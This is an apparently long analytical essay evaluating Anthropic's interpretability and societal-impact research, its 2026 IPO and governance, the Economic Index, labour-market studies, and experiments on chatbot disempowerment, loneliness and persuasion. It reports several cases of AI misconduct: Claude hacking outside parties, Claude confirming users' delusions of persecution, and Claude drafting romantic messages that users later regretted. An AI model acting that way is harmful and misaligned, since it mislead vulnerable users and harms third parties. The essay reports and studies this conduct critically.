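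These replies show that the field was making progress, so its poor record in earlier years may not predict its later results, but they don't show that those results make anyone safer. Amodei conceded this when he wrote that a gap remained between abstract theory and practical value, and that researchers had found only a small number of these chains of concepts, by hand, out of millions that probably exist.

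A portfolio can also include research that is likely to fail, provided that success would be valuable enough. But this argument only justifies giving such research some funding, not any particular amount. The 2023 plan contains no budget, so it cannot show whether the next million dollars should go to interpretability, better behavioural tests, or a study of job loss.

### Whether the research serves the company

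Anthropic has openly acknowledged that safety research can make money. Amodei planned to apply interpretability commercially to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers need reasons for decisions such as mortgage assessments. He added that competitors who disliked this prospect should invest more in interpretability themselves.

The Tech Trenches blogger calls "responsible AI company" a market position, not a moral one. HackerNoon's Japanese-language article *アントロピックの安全性と成長に関する380億ドルの質問* raises a similar suspicion about societal research. It describes the Societal Impacts team's work as rigorous, but argues that the findings can justify regulation that Anthropic can already meet and smaller rivals struggle to afford. This is a possible motive, not evidence that anyone distorted a result.

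Anthropic's description of the team's purpose has changed somewhat. In 2023 the company wanted its societal research to help policymakers and researchers reduce harm and spread the benefits of AI widely. According to the team's current page, its two main tasks are measuring real-world impact and improving Anthropic's own models and products. Improving Claude may be the quickest way to help its users, but it will do little about job loss.

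Amodei's reply to Calvin is the fullest defence of the company's sincerity. He listed decisions that had lost it money or political goodwill, including filters against biological misuse that also block legitimate biologists. He also said Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Mowshowitz's summary of the list includes detailed safety reports but no spending on interpretability or on the study of societal impacts. The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but it provides little evidence about whether these two research programmes are worth their cost.

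Anthropic's motives matter more when outsiders can't repeat the work because only the company has the model and the records. After incidents in which Claude hacked outside parties, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Interpretability researchers hope to determine whether such behaviour comes from bad settings or from a model's goals, but an answer that only Anthropic could check would do little to convince its critics.

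### The 2026 report and prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic published its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of what it says will be annual reports on progress towards its charter. The report has five "pillars". The first two are solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. The other three concern democracy and global stability, prosperity and human flourishing, and the sharing of AI's benefits. Both dangers from 2023 are still recognisable, but the company now describes its social aims mostly as benefits to achieve, where it once wrote of disruption that could be catastrophic. Neither interpretability nor societal-impact research is a pillar, which is reasonable because the pillars are outcomes.

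The first pillar is an aim, not a claim of success. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, compares it with a public statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic. Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, and wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If he is right, the optimistic scenario looks unlikely, and the techniques for the harder scenarios are not ready.

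The report also shows how societal research can be useful and still serve as publicity for the developer. In her foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, uses a study of about 81,000 Claude users to illustrate what people want from AI, such as more time for life outside work. According to Anthropic, the study also asked what people feared AI might do, but a developer can choose the more attractive findings for a foreword.

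Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October commits the company to one kind of societal research, the study of economic disruption. In the passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic says that it maintains an index of how people use Claude across the economy and that its researchers model AI's possible future effects. It also commits $200 million to working with governments on the subject. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes an admission that the effects of regular Claude use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood".

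The length of the prospectus's risk section is a poor measure of the company's priorities. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, but Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies planning to sell shares commonly list many risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was struck by how little the company made of the worst dangers. In his reading, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical matter, and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

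Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to anyone other than investors, and calls for a second prospectus written for the public. The Public Benefit Report partly serves that purpose, but it is Anthropic's assessment of itself. It closes with a commentary from the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

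Anthropic completed the share sale in November and raised $81.3 billion. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts said commercial pressure could now cloud safety decisions, such as whether to delay a risky model. The voting rules protect the company from some of that pressure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect a majority of the board, and a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside investors can't outvote the founders to cut a research budget.

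The trust is less secure, because the founders can dissolve it if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. The company must also balance profit against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That purpose doesn't mention either kind of research, so the funding for each will depend largely on whether the founders and directors still believe the 2023 argument.

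## Measuring AI use and its effect on work: the Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets detailing what people use Claude for, sorted by the kind of work involved. Anthropic started it in 2025 to study the effects of AI on jobs. Researchers would need other evidence, such as employment records and interviews with employers, to find out whether anyone has lost a job because of how people use Claude.

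### The Anthropic Institute's agenda

In March 2026 Anthropic brought its Societal Impacts team, its Frontier Red Team and its economic researchers together in a new Anthropic Institute, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic also announced new hires, including the economist Anton Korinek and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. The Institute began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

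Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda in May. Its four areas are the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems "in the wild", and AI-driven research and development. One question is how people will become experts if AI takes over the work that paralegals, junior analysts and other beginners have traditionally learned from. Another is whether AI companies and governments could adjust how fast AI spreads through a particular industry, much as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation. The Institute also wants to know what happens to people's beliefs when much of the population consults the same few models.

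The index mainly serves the first area. In the agenda, Anthropic promised to publish more detailed index data more often, to give early warning of disruption. In mid-November, though, the index's web page still listed its last update as 26 June. The economists had published several other studies in the meantime, but nearly five months is a long gap for an early warning, especially from a company that expects AI to change work very quickly.

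### How Clio sorts conversations

The data come from Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, which uses Claude to read conversations so that researchers don't have to. Anthropic describes the process in its account of a pilot with outside researchers. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The system then groups the answers into categories, or clusters, and shows the researcher only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

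Suppose one person asks Claude how to get a deposit back from a landlord in Leeds, another asks about a rent increase in Boston, and thousands of others ask similar things. Claude might answer the researcher's question with "recovering a deposit" for the first and "disputing a rent increase" for the second. The final category might be "legal advice for tenants", with 2% of conversations and no mention of the landlord, Leeds or Boston.

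This works only if the category is large. If only one person asked about a rare illness, even a general description could identify them to someone who knew them. A system like this therefore has to merge or leave out very small groups. In one chart of its June 2026 report, for example, Anthropic merged occupations with few survey respondents into groups with similar exposure to AI. The company also puts results through a legal and privacy review, and Imperial College London audited the data from the pilot.

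The same protection makes mistakes hard to catch. A badly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and nobody can read the conversations to check. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by revising their questions many times over several weeks.

Researchers can check some of Claude's labels against automatic computer records. Anthropic did this for Claude Code, its programming tool, and found that more than 90% of the sessions Claude had labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how many coding sessions Claude missed. There is also no comparable record of whether someone who asked for legal advice was asking for their employer or for themselves.

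### From conversations to occupations

To connect AI use with work, Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation typically do. The conversation counts towards the occupation that usually performs that task. If someone asks Claude to summarise a contract, this might count as paralegal work, even if the person asking is a lawyer, a student or a shop owner.

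Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify the jobs of the people making requests. Its June report shows that people's jobs can differ greatly from the tasks they request. Managers made up 23% of the people who answered a linked survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, probably because managers also use Claude for many other tasks.

The index also separates augmentation, in which the person and Claude work on a task together, from automation, in which the person hands over the task with little further input. The two patterns Anthropic counts as automation are a plain instruction, such as a request to translate a document, and a feedback loop, such as a request to edit an email followed by a request to make it more casual.

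These labels classify conversations, so they don't measure what happens to jobs. A translator who gives Claude a dull document so she can work on a difficult one has automated a task and kept her job. If a company dismisses its translators because one manager can now work through the documents with Claude, the manager's conversations would be classified as augmentation.

A separate measure, the usage index, divides a region's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by Appel, McCrory and colleagues, the third in the series, used it in September 2025 to compare use between regions. Here is how the index works for two invented regions.

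| | Share of Claude use | Share of working-age population | Usage index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 3% | 2% | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 |
| Region B | 1% | 4% | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

A value of 1 means that a region uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Region A uses it at one and a half times that rate and region B at a quarter of it, so the average working-age person in A uses Claude six times as much as the average working-age person in B. If use doubled everywhere, both values would stay the same. The measure also covers only Claude, so many people in region B might use ChatGPT instead.

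A similar ratio works for tasks. Anthropic (2025) reported that people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average. Software engineering was still far ahead of other uses in almost every country and US state, and translation was not the most popular use in Brazil.

### What the reports have found

The launch announcement, *The Anthropic Economic Index*, presented an initial report based on millions of anonymised conversations and released the dataset behind it. In January 2025, the ten most common tasks made up 21% of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The company has since tracked how that share has changed and, more recently, what people use Claude for. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* gives the following figures for Claude.ai.

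| | January 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| Work | | 46% | 45% |
| Personal use | | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | | 19% | 12% |

The February figures come from the fifth report, which used a million conversations from Claude.ai and the API, the service through which companies build Claude into their own software. Use on Claude.ai had become more varied, partly because newer users asked everyday questions about topics such as sports scores and home maintenance. API use had become more concentrated, and the ten most common tasks rose from 28% to 33% of the total. People had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations.

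For the fourth report, Anthropic (2026) introduced five measures, which it calls primitives: how complex a task is, the skill it requires, its purpose, how much autonomy Claude has, and whether Claude succeeds. Anthropic measured them by asking Claude the same questions about every conversation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the sample consisted of a million chats and a million API transcripts from November 2025, and Anthropic roughly halved its estimate of how much AI could raise productivity once it took Claude's failures into account. It counts in the researchers' favour that they published a result unwelcome to a company selling Claude, but they still relied on Claude to judge whether it had succeeded.

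In the same sample, 52% of conversations counted as augmentation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Such a small majority could easily disappear if Anthropic defined the feedback loop differently.

The fifth report also found that experienced users succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newcomers on similar tasks. The Decoder interprets this as people getting better with practice. That may be right, but people who get poor results from Claude may also be more likely to stop using it, which would leave mostly the more successful ones to become experienced users.

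The June 2026 report is the newest in the series. Earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, but for this one Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously and could follow use by the hour. People asked for recipes most often around 6 p.m. and for sleep advice around 5 a.m. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a seven-day sample from that week could have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about tax.

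Anthropic also began to record what each conversation produced. About 93% of conversations in its chat service and in Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks, produced something that Claude could classify. Explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%.

The June report also shows that Claude's autonomy varies with the product people use. Writing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of discussion with Claude in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code even when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. A rise in autonomy across the index could therefore come from people switching products, even if their work stayed the same.

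The report's survey linked the answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their Claude sessions. About 10% thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year. Respondents were more worried about others, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job. People who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security.

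This optimism is weak evidence of how workers in general feel. Roughly 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up only 4% of US employment, and women were 12% of the sample. People who have already lost their jobs to AI are also less likely to be regular Claude users with work to delegate.

### Why use is a poor measure of job loss

An insurer employs ten clerks who each write 50 letters a week. With Claude, each clerk can write 100. The insurer could dismiss five clerks and have the other five write all 500 letters. Or it could keep all ten, who would write the same 500 letters in half the time and spend the rest of the week on the phone to customers. Claude's records would contain 500 letters either way, so the number of letters wouldn't show whether anyone had lost their job.

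Usage records can't show how many people an employer has, how many it would have employed without AI, or whether demand for its services has grown, even if Claude classifies every conversation perfectly. They also leave out work that people do with other companies' models, and they contain no information about people whom nobody hired.

Anthropic similarly concedes in the June report that usage data "only carries so much information". It expects AI's effects to appear in employment and productivity figures as well as in its own records. The records are still useful for deciding where to look, because AI will probably affect the occupations where people use it most before others.

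*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), by two economists at Anthropic, uses records of Claude use to measure each occupation's "observed exposure" to AI. The measure combines what a language model could do in an occupation with what people already do with Claude, and it gives automated uses more weight. For example, if a model could do eight of an occupation's ten tasks and people use Claude for three, the occupation's theoretical exposure is 80% and its observed exposure, before weighting, is 30%. The economists could then compare employment in occupations with high and low exposure.

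Anthropic's researchers published this measure in March 2026, before they expected to find much disruption. They hoped that early groundwork would identify disruption "more reliably" than an analysis done afterwards, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). Choosing a measure before knowing the result is sensible because it leaves researchers less room to pick one that produces the answer they want.

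### Evidence from employment records and employers

Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since the release of ChatGPT. According to TechInformed, they also found tentative evidence that hiring into these occupations had slowed for people aged 22 to 25. Three days after publication, they corrected a chart comparing hiring rates, which had swapped the labels for the most exposed and the unexposed group.

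The two findings are compatible. A graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't usually count as an unemployed programmer, so unemployment in an occupation can stay flat while beginners struggle to enter it.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who don't work for Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in a Stanford study updated in August 2026. They found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

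Showing that AI caused the gap is harder. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, and many can be done from home. If remote work has made employers less willing to train beginners, hiring of young people could have fallen in the same occupations without AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare jobs with similar exposure to AI but different amounts of remote work.

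Interviews with employers can give more direct evidence of the cause. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), Nathan Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means "they don't fire you, they just don't hire you", gives the counts. Only two companies had eliminated a position through automation and dismissed the person who held it. Five others had dismissed people who refused to use AI, and ten had hired people because of AI, mostly to introduce it and provide technical support. But two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI.

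Nine companies had also cut their contractors, including developers, customer service staff and lawyers. One financial company dropped well over a hundred contractors abroad, whose job losses would not appear in US unemployment figures.

All 58 companies were Anthropic customers, and the sample was neither random nor representative, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to employers in general. A manager's estimate of how many people the company would have hired without AI is also a guess. Still, the interviews offer a believable explanation of why researchers find few layoffs and a worse job market for beginners.

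Anthropic's own workforce shows some of the same pattern. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. A fast-growing company can still hire more junior staff while their share of hiring falls. Few employers have reorganised their work around AI as thoroughly as Anthropic has.

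These results are in some tension with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level jobs. In July 2026 McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. But both could be right, since McCrory was describing what had happened so far and Amodei was forecasting future job losses.

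Landymore reports in *Bot In Business* that when Bloomberg asked whether one of the index reports supported Amodei's prediction, Sarah Heck, then Anthropic's head of external affairs, answered "We don't know". In September 2026, the economics team released a model that lets people explore different futures, but the team didn't predict which was more likely. According to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI in the most extreme scenario, and fewer than half of them find new ones. In the mildest, AI raises growth slightly and has little effect on workers.

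### Who can check the figures

The Institute's inside access gives it what Anthropic calls a "unique vantage point," but also makes its work hard to check. Anthropic chooses the questions and decides what to publish, and Claude classifies the conversations.

The commercial incentives conflict. A report that AI causes few layoffs may reassure customers and governments, while a warning of mass job loss advertises how capable the product is. The disagreement between McCrory and Amodei suggests that the economists don't simply repeat the company's position, but it can't show whether anyone would have published a finding that seriously threatened sales.

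Outside researchers can use the data that Anthropic releases to test its conclusions about jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, used the index to study 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They compared changes in pay and employment in occupations that use AI heavily with changes in the other occupations. Researchers who take this approach still have to trust Anthropic's figures for AI use.

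Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* criticises Anthropic, OpenAI and others for sharing aggregate analyses without the underlying data. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, released the full text of more than 250,000 queries to its own scientific tools. That makes its conclusions much easier to check, but Claude users often discuss their health, money or relationships, so Anthropic has good reason not to publish those conversations.

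Anthropic's main answer to the problem is a pilot it described in August 2026. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed their own study of roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. The researchers were otherwise free to publish their results, even if these were inconvenient for the company.

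The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude, which experiments on users' wellbeing can examine more directly. METR's early results suggested that newer models save programmers more time, but its estimates relied partly on Claude's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. In an earlier study, METR found that such guesses correlated with real completion times.

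Outside researchers controlled the questions in the pilot but had much less control over the measurement. They never saw the original conversations, and privacy reviews left no time for the repeated revisions that Anthropic's own staff rely on. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations with more casual and creative use than the Claude data. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described how users had evaded its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed.

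A stronger check would let an outside auditor read a random sample of conversations under strict confidentiality and compare them with Claude's labels. Users would lose some privacy and would have to agree to this. Without such a check, outsiders can disagree with Anthropic's interpretation but can't measure how often its classifications are wrong.

### The $200 million fund for outside research

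In July 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to outside research on how society could prepare for AI's economic effects. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets five priorities: how employers introduce AI, how people retrain and find new work, how income support should change, how workers could own a stake in AI-driven growth, and which public investments help most.

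The fund is meant for large experiments. One suggestion is a "fire drill" in which a US state rapidly expands selected retraining programmes to see whether they still work at that scale. Others include guaranteed jobs for displaced workers and long-term income payments large enough to live on. Anthropic will also consider studies of taxes on AI companies' profits or on computing power. It could therefore fund research that supports taxing Anthropic, which is a better sign of independence than a general promise to support outside research.

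Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and Anthropic won't directly fund anything below $1 million. At those sizes, the money would cover between 7 and 40 projects. Anthropic says its earlier programme offered researchers $10,000 to $50,000 for work they could finish within six months, and that it struggled to manage many small grants. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply to the new fund, but individuals can't apply on their own behalf.

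Large grants make sense for testing a jobs guarantee, which would be impossible with $50,000. But they also concentrate the money in a few institutions, which may hesitate to criticise a funder that could pay for their next project. The priorities concern how governments and employers should respond to disruption, and none covers an independent check of Anthropic's usage data. Researchers who want to check that data still depend on access to Anthropic Insights, and the company has not yet decided how far to expand it.

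## Experiments on users' beliefs, judgement and wellbeing

The records behind the Anthropic Economic Index show what people ask Claude to do, but not how its answers affect them. Someone who asks whether a partner's silence is a sign of cheating may come away thinking more clearly or believing something false. Real conversations can contain signs of such harm, but a randomised experiment can show more reliably whether the chatbot caused it.

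### Distorted beliefs, values and actions in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest, although she doesn't really think so. Or she might ask it to write her public comment, then send the comment even though it doesn't reflect her position.

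Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where they want. Deferring to advice counts only if it leads to false beliefs or to choices that don't fit the person's values.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has this potential over a patient, who depends on the doctor for information and treatment, but a good doctor doesn't misuse it. A conversation rated severe was therefore risky but did not necessarily harm anybody.

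Claude rated the conversations using Clio, the same system that supplies the Economic Index. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233, or about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic would be a mild risk to the user's beliefs, and confirming a delusion about a government plot would be a severe one. Opus also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, for example during a mental health crisis.

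The most common severe risk was to beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. In a million conversations, that makes 1,000,000 × 0.00076 = 760.

| What Claude detected | Share of conversations | Expected number per million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 760 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 480 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 180 |
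| Severe vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | about 3,300 |

The researchers looked for signs of actual harm in both moderate and severe cases, so the 480 are not a subset of the 760. They probably missed some harm, because a user who regrets sending a message may never return to the chat to say so.

Claude often agreed too eagerly with false beliefs that users already held, and seldom invented them. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude treated ordinary events as proof, with words like "CONFIRMED". In another, it wrote complete romantic messages for users, including emojis, and told them when to send them. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and one summary quotes the phrase "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships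 and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their values were rated much lower, which makes sense, since many of those users had already expressed regret.

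Training a model on users' ratings may therefore reward the behaviour that misleads people. But users rated each conversation as a whole, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more challenging replies.

The researchers therefore also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer. Developers use such models to train chatbots. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model rated highest. Choosing those answers did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Ordinary training may do little to remove the problem, at least on artificial prompts like these.

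In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released. The researchers don't attribute the rise to either model, because it continued gradually over several months and the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

The weakest part of the study is the automated labelling. To check it, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. That is respectable, but severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate matters. Of a million conversations, about 73,500 would pass the first screening. If Opus wrongly rated one in 150 of these as severe, it would produce 490 false cases, nearly two-thirds of the 760. A check on 50 conversations is too small to rule out an error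 rate that low. The study also misses real cases, since the screening discarded about 12% of moderate and severe ones in a separate test.

Sharma and colleagues answer that their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise rate. They published their prompts so that other developers can apply the same test to their own chatbots. The figure of 760 per million is best read as "somewhere in the hundreds", which is still a lot of people for a product with millions of users. The researchers recommend training that considers users' long-term interests, but report no change to Claude as a result of the study.

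### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied whether people become lonelier over a month of talking to a chatbot, which single conversations can't reveal. They combined records of real use with a randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both parts, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the trial.

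For the first part, the researchers used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice on at least one day.

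Power users showed more emotional cues, but these came mostly from a few people. Most power users almost never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small number triggered some in over half of their conversations. An average across the platform could easily hide an effect on this minority. The researchers also tracked power users over time and found that emotional use stayed level or declined for most but grew for some.

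In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers could compare answers with conversations for roughly 400 respondents, and those who considered it a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, although people who answer a pop-up survey may not be typical users.

In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text ones. This is consistent with the suspicion about speech, but perhaps people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud.

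The trial could test this because it randomly assigned participants to different ways of using ChatGPT. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100 for finishing. Each person used one of three modes, which were text, a neutral voice and a more expressive "engaging" voice. Each also had one of three daily tasks, which were to discuss a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for), a set non-personal topic, or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

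When researchers randomly assigned people to use voice or text, voice users no longer showed clearly more emotional cues. Fang and colleagues found the most emotional exchanges in text. The large difference in ordinary use therefore probably came from the kind of people who choose voice.

Participants also answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). The table shows the estimated differences in three of the final scores, adjusted for starting scores and time spent with the chatbot. A negative number means a better outcome.

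| Randomly assigned condition | Compared with | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Emotional dependence (scale 1–5) | Problematic use (scale 1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice | Text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice | Text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics | Free choice of topic | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These differences are all statistically significant but tiny. The largest is about a ninth of one step on a five-point scale. Neither voice clearly changed how much people socialised, though there was weak evidence of an increase with the engaging voice.

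Adjusting for time also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the assigned mode affected how long people used ChatGPT. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4 minutes. The table compares people as if they had spent equal time, so it doesn't measure the full effect of giving somebody a voice chatbot.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Heavy use may have reduced contact with friends, but people who socialised less at the start also went on to use ChatGPT slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting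 scores, which removes part of this problem, but a break-up in the second week, for example, could still cause both more chatting and more loneliness.

People who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it at the end, as were people who had used companion chatbots before. The same caution applies to these results, which came from exploratory analyses and which Fang and colleagues present as ideas for later experiments.

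On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less. Since there was no comparison group without a chatbot, holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely. It is better evidence that the choice between text and voice matters little for people who use ChatGPT for about five minutes a day.

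Phang and colleagues concede that the trial was short, relied on participants' descriptions of their own feelings, and gave many of them topics they hadn't chosen. They argue that the two parts of their research compensate for each other, because the platform records show natural use and the trial provides control. This argument holds for the comparison of voice and text, but neither part can show how months of heavy use affect a person. The researchers recommend that future studies focus on the heaviest users.

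The trial could have missed harm for two other reasons. More than 60% of the people recruited did not complete it, and those who had a bad experience may have been more likely to leave. The first measurement of dependence also came after a week of use, so any earlier increase could have been missed.

Phang and colleagues published the instructions for their classifiers so that other developers could use them. They end their paper with questions for researchers and don't announce any change to ChatGPT.

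### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Persuasion is easier to test than loneliness, because researchers can measure an opinion just before and just after one conversation. An earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg, published in *Science* in 2025, found that AI models changed political attitudes most when instructed to supply plenty of information. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted how far people's opinions moved. It remained unclear whether AI could persuade better than skilled human persuaders.

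*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four randomised experiments with 6,923 participants. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also funded the research.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, which together moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control chat.

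| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate estimate within the second experiment, so that row adds up to slightly more than the others.)

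The researchers set up the experiments to help the debaters do well. The group, which included four world champions, voted on which positions to argue, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

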